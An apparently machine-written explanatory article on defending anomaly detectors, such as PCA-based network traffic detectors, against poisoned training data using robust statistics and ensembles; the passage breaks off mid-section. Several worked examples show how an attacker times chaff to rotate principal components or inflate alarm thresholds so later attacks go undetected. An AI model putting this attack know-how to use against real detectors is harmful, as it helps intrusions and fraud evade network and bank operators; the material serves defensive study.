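# Robust statistics and ensembles as defenses against poisoned training data in anomaly detectors

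## Anomaly detectors that learn from data an attacker can reach

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal data and raises an alarm when something deviates from it beyond a threshold. Banks use these detectors to catch fraud, and network operators use them to catch intrusions and floods of hostile traffic. Because the detector learns from recorded data, anyone who can plant records in that data can change what it later lets through. One defense is to find and remove the planted records. Another is to build the detector so that planted records do limited damage even if nobody finds them, which is the aim of robust statistics and ensembles of models.

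### Building a detector and retraining it

The designer of an anomaly detector first chooses its features, the numbers that describe each observation. One much-studied detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities, uses the volume of traffic on each link. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, count 54 such features per time slice on Abilene, an American research network. The designer then chooses a model of normal data. The backbone detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Link volumes tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions account for most of the variation. The score of a new observation is the size of the part that those directions don't account for, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

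Other detectors follow this scheme with a different model. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection*, Yuan and Wu (2022) distinguish detectors that estimate how probable an observation is, detectors that draw a boundary around normal data (classically, the one-class support vector machine), and detectors that, like PCA, compress an observation and measure the error in reconstructing it. Some detectors fit none of these categories. The local outlier factor, for instance, compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

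Attacks are scarce in most records, so detectors usually train on unlabelled data, often on the assumption that all of it is normal. The backbone detector gets no labels and can identify anomalies only after training, by which time those in the training data have already affected the model.

Normal traffic drifts, and a detector with an old model would raise alarms at harmless changes, so operators retrain it. Huang and colleagues, for example, retrained their backbone detector every week on the previous week's traffic. An attacker can therefore influence next week's training set by sending traffic through the network this week. *WAPP* (2026), which concerns a firewall that learns from live web traffic which requests to permit, counts the training data as part of the system's attack surface for this reason. Industrial plants often retrain their detectors from archives instead, and attack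 data can end up in the training set by accident. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) mentions missing labels, misaligned event times and careless merging of exported files as ways this can happen.

Retraining can also turn a weak attack into a strong one, because the current model is often used to select the next model's training data. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) illustrates this with a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its data. The attacker adds points on one side, which shifts the mean and the sphere slightly, and after several rounds the sphere covers the spot where the real attack will lie. Keeping all past data makes this much harder, since the number of points the attacker needs then grows exponentially with the distance the sphere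 must move, as Huang and colleagues report. But a mean over all past data also barely responds to the legitimate changes in the data that retraining is meant to track.

### Misses, false alarms and the detection curve

A detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and poisoned training data can make either error more frequent. For example, a hypothetical test might cover 10,000 time intervals, 100 of which contain an attack.

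| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 intervals) | 80 | 20 |
| Normal (9,900 intervals) | 198 | 9,702 |

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of normal intervals that set off an alarm, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Because normal intervals far outnumber attacks, even this low rate makes 198 of the 278 alarms false. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would get 99% of the intervals right, more than this detector's 97.8%. Many studies therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught (80%) and the share of alarms that are genuine (29%), which is 0.42 in this example.

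All these figures are for a single threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal interval, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nelson used ROC curves to compare a traffic detector with and without poison in its training data.

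Both the ROC curve and the error rates at the working threshold are worth checking, because poisoning can affect them differently. Poisoning that only raises the threshold does not change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays the same while attacks go undetected. Poisoning that distorts the model itself can lower the curve too. Regardless of poisoning, a high AUC is weak evidence that a detector is usable, because it averages over false positive rates that no operator would accept. Anomaly detection needs low false positive and false negative rates at the same time, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out.

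### Poison and the people who place it

Poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the learned model serves the attacker. The usual measure of its extent is the contamination fraction, ε, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. If an attacker adds k records to N clean ones, ε is k/(N + k). Ozbek and colleagues state their budgets relative to the clean records alone, so their 10% budget should be read as a contamination fraction of 9.1% when compared with studies that report ε. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) remark that it is hard to see how a detector could learn anything useful at ε = 1. They concentrate on values between 0 and 1, and ask how much control the attacker needs.

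They also separate two aims an attacker may have. An integrity attack aims to raise the false negative rate so that a later attack goes unnoticed, while an availability attack aims to cause so many false alarms that the detector becomes useless. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues presented an early version of this taxonomy.

Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, gives an example of each aim. In the first, the attacker injected chaff, extra traffic that distorts the model of normal traffic, into the training data of the PCA-based backbone detector. Chaff that increased traffic by 10% multiplied the false negative rate by about seven. Huang and colleagues report a rise from 3.67% to 28% for an attacker who could see traffic only at the point of entry. The second example targeted a spam filter, which learns from labelled mail and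 so is not an anomaly detector, but the same principle applies. When messages stuffed with ordinary words made up 1% of its training set, the filter blocked 40% of legitimate mail. This attack can also achieve the first aim, because someone whose filter hides legitimate mail will probably switch it off and then receive the spam as well.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, a black-box attacker has little or none but can send queries, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on secrets one cannot realistically keep. They also compare several attackers who know different amounts about the data. One adds chaff at random, another sees the current volume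 on the link where the chaff enters, and a third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know as much as the third, but that case is included to find the limit of what this kind of poisoning could do.

Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who insert data from those who alter existing data. A spammer inserts a limited number of messages, each of which can contain anything. An attacker on a backbone network alters data, because each record covers a time interval in which thousands of other people are also sending traffic. This attacker may change every record in the training set, but each only slightly, and in the backbone experiments could only add traffic, not delay or discard it. Robust statistics usually assumes that a small fraction ε of the records may take any value. When the attacker changes every record slightly, ε is formally 1 and tells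 us very little about the attack. The size of the change is a better measure, so the traffic studies use chaff volume.

Ozbek and colleagues tested both kinds of contamination on eleven detectors, using data from a water-treatment testbed. Inserting randomly chosen attack records, at a budget of 1%, cut the F1 of the local outlier factor from 0.88 to 0.40. Adding random noise to existing normal records hardly hurt any detector, but the noise was small and untargeted, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who alter records with a goal.

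The same caution applies to Ozbek and colleagues' PCA detector, which never lost more than 0.045 in F1. Huang and colleagues had used a modest amount of chaff to blind a PCA detector, but their attacker shaped the chaff to add variance along the route that the later attack would take. Ozbek and colleagues inserted attack records without optimizing them against any detector, then reset each threshold on clean, labelled data. A detector can perform well under those conditions and still be easy for an attacker to poison.

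### Removing poison or tolerating it

Huang and colleagues and Barreno and colleagues both divide defenses against poisoning into those that remove malicious data before training and those that harden the learner against it. Their example of removal is a test called Reject On Negative Impact. The defender trains one classifier without the suspect record and another with it, compares the two on records with known labels, and drops the record if it causes substantially more errors. In their spam experiments, the test caught all the word-stuffed messages. It also slightly changed the filter's ordinary performance, lowering the share of legitimate mail it classified correctly from 98% to 95% and raising the share of spam it classified correctly from 80% to 87%.

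This test is hard to apply to anomaly detectors because its quiz set needs labels, which such detectors usually lack. A cleaning step must also decide whether to keep or delete each record. If it deletes a rare but harmless event, such as a yearly backup, the detector will probably raise an alarm at the next one. If it keeps a poisoned record, an ordinary learner will give that record full weight.

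A tolerant learner does not need to know which training values are poisoned. The median, for example, discards nothing, but it counts an extreme value as just one value above the middle, no matter how far above it is.

The two responses overlap. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a robust mean and covariance computed from the most compact subset of the data. Records outside that subset get zero weight in the computation, which is equivalent to deleting them. ANTIDOTE, a 2009 traffic detector with a robust form of PCA and a robust threshold, also has features of both responses. Huang and colleagues classify it as robust learning, and credit it both with reducing the effect of outliers and with rejecting poisonous training data. The approaches still differ in what they produce. Cleaning yields a data set that any learner can use afterwards, whereas the MCD selects records as a by-product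 of fitting one particular model, and may give zero weight to an unpoisoned record that lies far from the rest.

Robust estimators are the older family of tolerant learners. An estimator is robust if its result changes little when arbitrary values replace a small share of the data. The median is robust, but the mean is not, because a single extreme value can shift it by any amount. Barreno and colleagues explain that robust statistics is well suited to security because it assumes that most of the data come from a well-behaved source and the rest from an unknown one, which it treats as an adversary in order to bound the harm. It also provides ways to compare estimators, such as the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its value on clean data. A designer using robust statistics keeps the detector's general design and replaces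 the fragile parts, such as the mean, variance or principal components, with robust counterparts.

Ensembles leave the individual model as it is but train many of them, on different portions of the data or with different features, and combine their outputs in the hope that poison which spoils some models will not spoil the combined result. The best-known method is bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the training set. Early evidence from spam filtering was encouraging but indirect. Huang and colleagues describe an ensemble built with bagging and random subsets of features that did no better than a single classifier when there was no attack and was significantly more robust under attack, but the attackers disguised their messages after training and did not alter the training data. Ozbek and colleagues did test contaminated training data, and their comparison includes an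 ensemble, the isolation forest, whose 100 trees were each trained on only 256 records. Its F1 did not fall measurably under any of the contaminations they tried. Barreno and colleagues had warned that protection against the worst case generally reduces average performance, and even when trained on clean data the isolation forest missed 42% of attacks, more than any other detector in the comparison.

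## Breakdown point and influence function, worked on one network link

Suppose an operator trains an anomaly detector on traffic from one network link, measured in eleven time slices. The readings, in arbitrary units and ascending order, are 94, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 106. The detector raises an alarm when a new reading exceeds the centre of the training readings plus three times their spread. How much an attacker can achieve by poisoning the training readings depends on how the operator computes the centre and the spread.

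### Two ways to set the threshold

The usual choice is the mean and standard deviation. The mean is 100. The squared distances from it add up to 132, and dividing by 10 (one less than the number of readings) gives a variance of 13.2 and a standard deviation of 3.63. The threshold is therefore 100 + 3 × 3.63, or about 110.9.

The robust method uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their median. The median is the sixth of the eleven readings, again 100. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, so the MAD is 3. On normally distributed data the MAD is about 0.67 times the standard deviation, so statisticians multiply it by 1.4826 to put the two on the same scale. The scaled MAD here is 4.45, and the threshold is about 113.3.

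Now an attacker replaces 94 and 96 by 200, which makes the contamination fraction 2/11, or 18%.

| | Centre | Spread | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, clean | 100 | 3.63 | 110.9 |
| Mean and standard deviation, poisoned | 119.1 | 40.1 | 239.4 |
| Median and scaled MAD, clean | 100 | 4.45 | 113.3 |
| Median and scaled MAD, poisoned | 102 | 4.45 | 115.3 |

A later attack that drives traffic to 200 now gets past the mean-based detector, while the median-based detector still raises an alarm. Most of the increase in the mean-based threshold comes from the standard deviation term, which grew by 109, while the mean rose by 19.

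The planted readings also raise the threshold above their own values, so an operator who cleaned the data by deleting everything more than three standard deviations above the mean would delete neither of them. Replacing only the 94 with a 200 raises the mean-based threshold to just over 200, so that reading would be kept too. Statisticians call this effect masking. The same deletion rule based on the median and the MAD would remove both planted readings.

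### The share of poison that breaks an estimate

The finite-sample breakdown point, which Donoho and Huber set out in 1983, is the smallest fraction k/n of the readings that an attacker must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. The attacker may choose any k of the n readings and replace them with any values.

For the mean, k is 1, because changing one reading can move the mean by any amount. For example, adding 11,000 to one of the eleven readings raises the mean by 1,000. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which is 1/11 here and approaches zero as the number of readings grows. The standard deviation also has a breakdown point of 1/n.

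The median is much harder to corrupt. If the attacker replaces five of the eleven readings, the median still can't exceed 106, because at least six readings would have to exceed 106 and only the five planted ones can. By the same argument, it can't fall below 94. With six planted readings, the attacker has a majority and can put the median anywhere. The breakdown point is therefore 6/11, and for long records it is practically one half.

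In *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) defines the breakdown point as the largest share of corrupted readings an estimator can tolerate, rather than the smallest share that breaks it. For eleven readings, this gives 0 for the mean and 5/11 for the median.

An attacker can break a measure of spread by making it grow without limit or shrink to zero. If the attacker replaces five readings, the median stays between 94 and 106, and the six untouched readings all lie within 12 of it, so the MAD is at most 12. Making the MAD grow without limit takes six replacements, but five are enough to shrink it to zero. If the attacker sets five readings to exactly 100, six of the eleven equal 100, so the MAD is zero and the threshold drops to 100. The detector then raises an alarm at every reading above 100, which is an availability attack using only ordinary values.

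Repeated values make it easier for the MAD to collapse to zero. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give its finite-sample breakdown point as one half minus the share of readings equal to the most common value, or zero if that is negative. If a link is idle in 40% of its time slices, the breakdown point is only about 10%, and if it is idle in more than half of them, the MAD is zero even without an attack. They propose a modified MAD whose breakdown point in the 40% case would be about 30%, the highest possible for any measure of spread that rescales with the data.

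Hampel's original definition, from 1968, concerns the whole distribution that the data come from and not a particular sample. If T(P) is the value of the estimator when the data have distribution P, the asymptotic breakdown point is

ε* = inf { ε > 0 : sup |T(Q) − T(P)| = ∞ },

where the supremum runs over all distributions Q within distance ε of P. In the simplest version, Q is a mixture (1 − ε)P + εH, in which a share ε of the data comes from a distribution H of the attacker's choosing. The mean then has a breakdown point of 0 and the median of 1/2.

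Hampel instead used the Prohorov distance. Two distributions are within ε of each other if one can turn the first into the second by moving a share ε of the data anywhere and the rest by no more than ε. The distance covers small changes to every record as well as large changes to a few. Hampel (2005) remarks in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* that statisticians can often forget this awkward distance but should be ready to use it when a problem needs it. Poisoning is such a problem when the attacker adds a little chaff to every time slice.

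### Why no estimator of the centre does better than one half

The mean and the median are both translation equivariant, meaning that if every reading rises by a, the estimate also rises by a. Any estimator of the centre with this property has a breakdown point of at most one half.

An even number of readings can be split into two halves. Raising every reading in the second half by *a* gives one altered data set, and lowering every reading in the first half by *a* gives another. Each altered set differs from the original in only half of its readings. But every reading in the first altered set exceeds its counterpart in the second by *a*, so their estimates must differ by exactly *a*. At least one of those estimates must therefore lie *a*/2 or more from the original estimate, and the attacker can make *a* as large as they like. With an odd number of readings, the attacker must alter a bare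 majority, which gives the 6/11 for 11 readings.

The upper limit on the breakdown point no longer applies once equivariance is given up. Davies and Gather point out that anyone who knows the possible range of the centre in advance can reach a breakdown point of 1. For instance, an operator could force the estimated centre to stay between 80 and 120 whatever the readings. That may be sensible for a link whose normal load is well understood, but a breakdown point of 1 is weak evidence of a good estimator on its own, since a constant that ignores the data also has one. A detector with a fixed threshold is immune to poisoning, but it can't follow legitimate growth in traffic.

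Equivariance is also a weakness when the attacker can alter every record. If chaff raises all eleven readings by 10, the median rises to 110 and the MAD stays at 3, so the robust threshold rises by 10, from 113.3 to 123.3. The mean-based threshold also rises by 10. Neither method can distinguish this shift from a real increase in demand.

Davies and Gather consider the link between equivariance and breakdown more fragile than most statisticians suppose. The proof needs the shifted half to match the original exactly. If a single reading is off by 0.01, one can construct an artificial translation-equivariant estimator that doesn't break down on that data set. Hampel guessed in reply that such an estimator would have a breakdown point of 0.005 once small displacements of the data count as contamination. The exact match is still the case to plan for in security, because an attacker who knows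 the readings can produce it.

With several links, the highest achievable breakdown point may be far lower. Hampel recalls that reaching one half seemed trivially easy until Maronna showed in 1976 that a well-behaved class of multivariate estimators can reach only about one divided by the number of dimensions. For the Abilene detector, which has 54 features, that would be less than 2%. The result applies to affine equivariant estimators, whose estimates transform with the data when the axes are rotated, stretched or sheared. Statisticians have since put much effort into reaching one half while keeping this property. Hampel finds it more reasonable in practice to give up exact equivariance, because gross errors often affect single coordinates. A faulty or poisoned link is one such coordinate.

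### The effect of a little poison

An attacker who controls 1% of the data can't break the median, but may still move it. The influence function gives the effect on an estimate of adding an infinitesimal share of data at a point x:

IF(x) = lim (T((1 − ε)P + εδₓ) − T(P)) / ε, as ε falls to 0.

Here δₓ is the distribution that puts all its weight on x. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. Multiplying it by a small ε gives approximately how far the estimate would shift if a share ε of the training data were poison at x.

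For the mean, write μ for its clean value. The contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx, so it has moved by ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives

IF(x) = x − μ.

This has no upper limit, since the attacker can always choose a larger x.

For the median m, suppose that the clean data have distribution function F and density f, and that the poison lies above m. The new median is the point where the clean data below it make up half of the total, so F must equal 1/(2(1 − ε)) there, which is about 1/2 + ε/2. Near m, F rises at the rate f(m), so the median has to move by about ε/(2f(m)). Poison below m moves it equally far the other way. Hence

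IF(x) = +1/(2f(m)) for x above m, and −1/(2f(m)) for x below m.

The median's influence function does not depend on how far x lies from the median. The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25 standard deviations for the median of normal data.

If clean traffic on the link is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 3.63, the median's sensitivity is about 4.55. In a long record, poison at 200 making up 1% of the data moves the mean by 1 and the median by about 0.05. The same share of poison at 2,000 moves the mean by 19 but the median still by only about 0.05. An attacker who plants only readings close to 100 moves the median more than the mean. For example, poison at 102 has an influence of 2 on the mean and 4.55 on the median.

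The spread matters more for the threshold. The standard deviation's influence function is ((x − μ)² − σ²)/(2σ), where μ and σ are the clean mean and standard deviation, so it grows with the square of x's distance from μ. The scaled MAD's influence function is bounded, with an absolute value of at most about 1.17σ on normal data. That 1% of poison at 200 would therefore raise the median-based threshold by about 0.17 and the mean-based threshold by about 22.

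The figure of 22 comes from the exact contaminated mean and standard deviation. The influence functions alone would have predicted a rise of about 42. An influence function is a derivative, so it is reliable only near the point where it is taken. Hampel introduced the breakdown point to indicate how far the linear approximation might stay useful. His rule of thumb is that, under mild conditions, the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The standard deviation has an asymptotic breakdown point of zero, so the rule gives no usable range for it. For the median, the rule suggests good accuracy up to 12.5% poison. On normal data with 10% very high poison, the influence function predicts a shift of 0.125 standard deviations, and the true shift is 0.140. At 40%, it predicts 0.50, and the true shift is 0.97.

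### M-estimators between the mean and the median

The mean is the value T that minimises the sum of squared distances to the readings, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. M-estimators generalise both by minimising the sum of ρ(u), where u is a reading's distance from T divided by the spread and ρ is a penalty function the designer chooses. If ψ is the derivative of ρ, the solution satisfies Σψ(u) = 0. The solution is also a weighted mean of the readings, with weights w(u) = ψ(u)/u. In practice, a program starts from the median, computes the weights, takes the weighted mean, and repeats the last two steps until the result settles.

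Huber's function treats readings near the centre as the mean does and distant ones as the median does. Its weight is 1 up to a distance of k spreads and k/|u| beyond that. Tukey's bisquare function reduces the weight smoothly to zero at c spreads and keeps it at zero beyond that. With the usual settings, k = 1.345 and c = 4.685, each loses about 5% of the mean's statistical efficiency on clean normal data. The two functions give the following results on the poisoned readings, with the scaled MAD of 4.45 as the spread.

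| | Weight at distance u | Weight of a reading of 200 | Estimated centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 119.1 |
| Huber | 1 up to k, then k/\|u\| | 0.06 | 102.4 |
| Tukey | (1 − (u/c)²)² up to c, then 0 | 0 | 101.1 |

The nine readings that the attacker left alone have a mean of 101.1, so Tukey's weights give almost the same estimate an operator would get by finding and deleting the poisoned readings. The weights can't restore the 94 and the 96 that the attacker replaced.

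These results depend on a robust estimate of the spread. If the operator scaled Huber's function by the poisoned standard deviation of 40.1 instead of the MAD, a reading would have to lie 54 units from the centre before its weight began to fall, and the estimated centre would be 113.1.

With the spread held fixed, the influence function of an M-estimator is proportional to ψ. Huber's ψ rises to k and stays there, so all distant readings have equally large influence. Tukey's ψ peaks at about 2.1 spreads from the center and returns to zero at 4.7. On the clean link, the peak lies near 109, below the alarm threshold of 113.3. An attacker who knows that the detector uses Tukey's weights would therefore plant readings near 109 rather than at 200.

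Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, found a breakdown point of 1/2 for symmetric penalties whose ψ is bounded and never decreases, which includes his own function. The result also holds when ψ falls back to zero, as long as ρ keeps growing. It doesn't cover Tukey's function, because Tukey's ρ levels off. With that function, the total penalty can be lowest at a tight cluster of poisoned readings instead of near the clean data, and how much poison this takes depends on how tightly the clean readings cluster. Less poison is enough if the program starts from a poor estimate. With only the two planted readings, a program that starts at 200 instead of at the median gives every clean reading zero weight and stays at 200.

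### Limited damage and missed attacks

A breakdown point of one half guarantees only that poisoning less than half the data cannot do unlimited damage. Loh calls it a very rough notion that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. On the example link, an attacker who replaces five of the eleven readings stays below the median's breakdown point but can still raise the robust threshold from 113.3 to as much as 159.4. To do this, the attacker keeps the 94 and the 106 and moves five readings between them to very high values. An attack at 150 would then go unnoticed. The influence function describes limited damage, but only for small amounts of poison, and 5/11 is far outside the range in which Hampel's rule supports it.

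Neither measure gives the false negative rate, because neither accounts for the size of the attacks. Suppose later attacks push traffic to levels spread evenly between 110 and 130. With clean training data, the mean-based detector misses about 5% of these attacks, and the median-based detector, whose threshold happens to be higher, misses about 17%. After the attacker plants the two readings of 200, the mean-based detector misses all the attacks and the median-based detector misses 27%. If the attacks instead reach 250 or more, both detectors catch every one, with or without the poison. The breakdown points are the same in all these cases. Nelson therefore judged the poisoning of the backbone detector by the share of later attacks that got through.

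## A traffic detector rebuilt on robust principal components

A detector that analyzes all the links of a backbone network together can detect surges that would be hard to see in any single link's history. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2004) introduced such a detector, based on PCA, in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied how to poison it and how to defend it in *Antidote*. Their defense, ANTIDOTE, computes the centre of the data, the principal components and the alarm threshold robustly.

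### From flows to a normal subspace

Traffic enters a backbone at one point of presence, typically in a city, and leaves at another. All traffic with the same entry and exit points forms an origin-destination flow. Operators want to know when a flow surges, but measuring every flow means collecting detailed records on all incoming links, which many of them can't afford. They do routinely collect the total volume on each link, and that total is the sum of the flows crossing the link. If the vector x holds the volumes of the flows and y the volumes on the links, then

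y = Ax.

The routing matrix A has a row for each link and a column for each flow, with a 1 where the flow crosses the link and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose a small network has link 1 from West to Central and link 2 from Central to East.

| | West to Central | Central to East | West to East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Link 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the three flows carry 300, 100 and 100 units, link 1 carries 400 and link 2 carries 200. A surge of 60 units from West to East adds 60 to the volume on both links, while a surge from Central to East adds volume only to link 2. Each flow therefore has its own direction in the space of link volumes, given by its column of A.

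Lakhina and colleagues recorded traffic on Abilene's 41 links (54 in the later poisoning studies) in ten-minute intervals for a week, which gave a matrix Y with 1,008 rows. After subtracting each link's mean, they computed the first principal component, the unit vector v that maximises ‖Yv‖. Each further component maximises the same quantity on the variation the earlier ones leave unexplained. Three or four components accounted for the vast majority of the variance on both Abilene and Sprint's European backbone. Sprint's first two components followed the daily rise and fall of traffic.

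To decide how many components count as normal, Lakhina and colleagues went through them in order and stopped at the first one whose time series strayed more than three standard deviations from its mean. This left four normal components in every data set. They span the normal subspace. If P is the matrix with these components as its columns, any new measurement y, with the mean subtracted, splits into two parts:

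y = PPᵀy + (I − PPᵀ)y.

The first part is the traffic that the model explains and the second is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold δ², for which Lakhina and colleagues used a formula by Jackson and Mudholkar known as the Q-statistic. Write λⱼ for the variance along component j, r for the number of normal components, and φᵢ for the sum of λⱼ to the power i over all components after the first r. Then

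δ² = φ₁ [ c√(2φ₂h²)/φ₁ + 1 + φ₂h(h − 1)/φ₁² ]^(1/h), with h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²).

Here φ₁ is the average squared residual, and the bracket determines how far above that average the threshold lies. The value of c comes from the normal distribution and depends on the false alarm rate the operator will accept. For a rate of 0.1%, c is 3.09. The formula's derivation assumes that traffic is normally distributed. Lakhina and colleagues had not checked that assumption closely, but they cited earlier work suggesting that the Q-statistic changes little without it, and the threshold worked well on their data. In one week of Sprint traffic, the detector caught all nine large anomalies and raised one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene, it caught five of six and raised ten false alarms in 1,002 normal intervals.

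### How chaff turns the subspace

The detector doesn't see all flows equally well. Lakhina and colleagues show that it is certain to catch a surge in a flow if the surge is larger than

2δ / (s√m),

where m is the number of links the flow crosses and s is the share of the flow's direction, measured as a length, that lies outside the normal subspace. PCA picks the directions of greatest variance, so the normal subspace tends to line up with the most variable flows. For those flows s is small, and a surge has to be larger to be caught. This is true without any attacker, but it also tells an attacker what to do: make the target flow more variable during training.

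Suppose the operator of the small network trains on eleven time slices and keeps one normal component. The table gives each link's deviation from its average. The attacker plans to flood the flow from Central to East, which crosses only link 2. The attacker adds 64 and 103 units of chaff to that flow in the two slices when link 1 is busiest.

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
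| Link 1 | −50 | −40 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Link 2, clean | −2 | −5 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | −4 | −3 |
| Link 2, poisoned | −2 | −5 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 60 | 100 |

In the clean data, link 1 has a variance of 1,100 and link 2 a variance of 11, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component therefore points along link 1, and a surge on link 2 falls entirely into the residual. With one residual direction and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the Q-statistic is about 11.2 times the residual variance, so δ² is 123 and the detector catches any surge on link 2 above δ = 11.1 units.

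The chaff raises link 2's total traffic by less than 8%, but its variance rises to 1,115 and its covariance with link 1 from 0 to 771. For a two-by-two covariance matrix, the angle θ between the first component and the link 1 axis satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 × covariance / (variance of link 1 − variance of link 2),

which gives 45°. The poison now affects detection in three ways. The average of link 2 has moved up by 15.2 units, so a surge looks smaller by that amount. Only cos 45°, or about 70%, of what remains falls into the residual. The residual variance has also grown from 11 to 336, partly because the turned component no longer follows the ordinary swings of link 1, and this raises δ to 61.3. A surge on link 2 must now exceed 102 units before the detector raises an alarm.

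Inspecting the training residuals wouldn't reveal the chaff either. The slice with the planted 60 has the smallest of the eleven residuals, about 3, while the largest, about 31, belongs to a slice the attacker never touched.

Chaff timed to rise with the ordinary traffic on link 1 turns the first component from the first unit added. If the chaff were uncorrelated with that traffic, the component would not move until link 2 became more variable than link 1, and would then turn by 90° at once.

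Nelson asked how an attacker on a real network, with complete knowledge of its past and future traffic, should distribute a fixed amount of chaff. The exact problem is hard to solve, so he solved a simpler one, finding the chaff that maximises the variance of the traffic along the target flow's direction. The solution puts all the chaff on the links of the target flow, although an attacker might expect to do better by poisoning some large flow that already dominates the principal components. The simplification assumes that the normal components all have equal variance, which Nelson acknowledges is false for real traffic, so the result gives good reason to expect the strategy to work but does not prove it optimal.

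*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that keeping more components gave no useful protection. This is expected, because each extra component captures the largest remaining variance, which the attacker can supply. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness to the original assumption that the training data contain nothing malicious. Routing outages can also distort the normal subspace, as Nelson notes, so even an accident can in effect violate this assumption.

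### Two routes to robust components

Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, so one way to make them robust is to estimate that matrix robustly, for example with the minimum covariance determinant, and then take its eigenvectors as usual. This yields all the components in one step, but it depends on a reliable estimate of every variance and covariance together, which for 54 links means 1,485 numbers.

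The other route, projection pursuit, never forms a covariance matrix. It projects the data onto a candidate direction, which leaves a single number per time slice, and measures the spread of those numbers. The first component is the direction with the greatest spread:

v = the unit vector w that maximises S(wᵀ(y₁ − c), …, wᵀ(y_T − c)),

where c is the centre of the data, T the number of time slices and S a measure of spread. If S is the standard deviation, v is the ordinary first principal component. ANTIDOTE uses the scaled MAD instead.

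The table compares the two measures on the poisoned data. The angle runs from link 1 at 0° to link 2 at 90°.

| Angle | Standard deviation | Scaled MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 33.2 | 44.5 |
| 22.5° | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| 45° | 43.3 | 28.3 |
| 67.5° | 40.7 | 18.2 |
| 90° | 33.4 | 4.4 |

The standard deviation peaks at 45°, while the scaled MAD peaks at 0°, where the peak would be with clean data. Both measures are below these peaks at angles between 0° and −90°.

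The MAD resists poisoning in every direction, just as it does on a single link, because each poisoned slice contributes only one value to any projection. The clean readings on link 2 span 10 units, so even with five poisoned slices the scaled MAD along link 2 could not exceed 14.8, however much chaff the attacker sent. More generally, Nelson cites a 1985 proof by Li and Chen that a projection-pursuit estimator has the same breakdown point as its measure of spread, which is one half for the MAD.

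A well-aimed attack is still possible despite that guarantee. Suppose the attacker leaves the busiest slice alone and uses chaff to raise link 2 to 36, 27, 18 and 9 in the four slices where link 1 is at 10, 20, 30 and 40. This takes 86 units of chaff, about half as much as before, and no reading is extreme. But along a direction at about 42°, all five busy slices now lie roughly 33 units from the median, and the scaled MAD rises to 48.9, above the 44.5 along link 1. The robust component turns by 42°, while the ordinary principal component turns by only 11°. To do this, the attacker had to alter 36% of the slices and know the robust method. Still, the MAD does not depend on how far away a distant value lies, and an attacker can exploit that by moving many values a short way.

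### PCA-GRID step by step

An eigenvector calculation finds the direction that maximises the standard deviation. No such calculation exists for the MAD, so a program has to search for the direction that maximises it. Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira (2007), in *Algorithms for Projection-Pursuit Robust Principal Component Analysis*, found that the existing search algorithm performed poorly on data with many variables and proposed a new one, which they developed for chemical measurements. Nelson calls it PCA-GRID and chose it for ANTIDOTE because it held up best against his poisoning attacks among the projection-pursuit methods he tried.

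The algorithm first centres the data by subtracting the spatial median, which extends the ordinary median to several dimensions. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements. On the poisoned data, the spatial median lies 3.3 units above the clean centre on link 2, while the mean lies 15.2 units above it. The choice of centre doesn't affect the search for directions, because the MAD subtracts its own median in every projection, but it does affect the residuals, which the detector later measures from that centre.

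**Searching one plane.** Given two perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂, every direction in their plane can be written as

w(φ) = cos φ · w₁ + sin φ · w₂,

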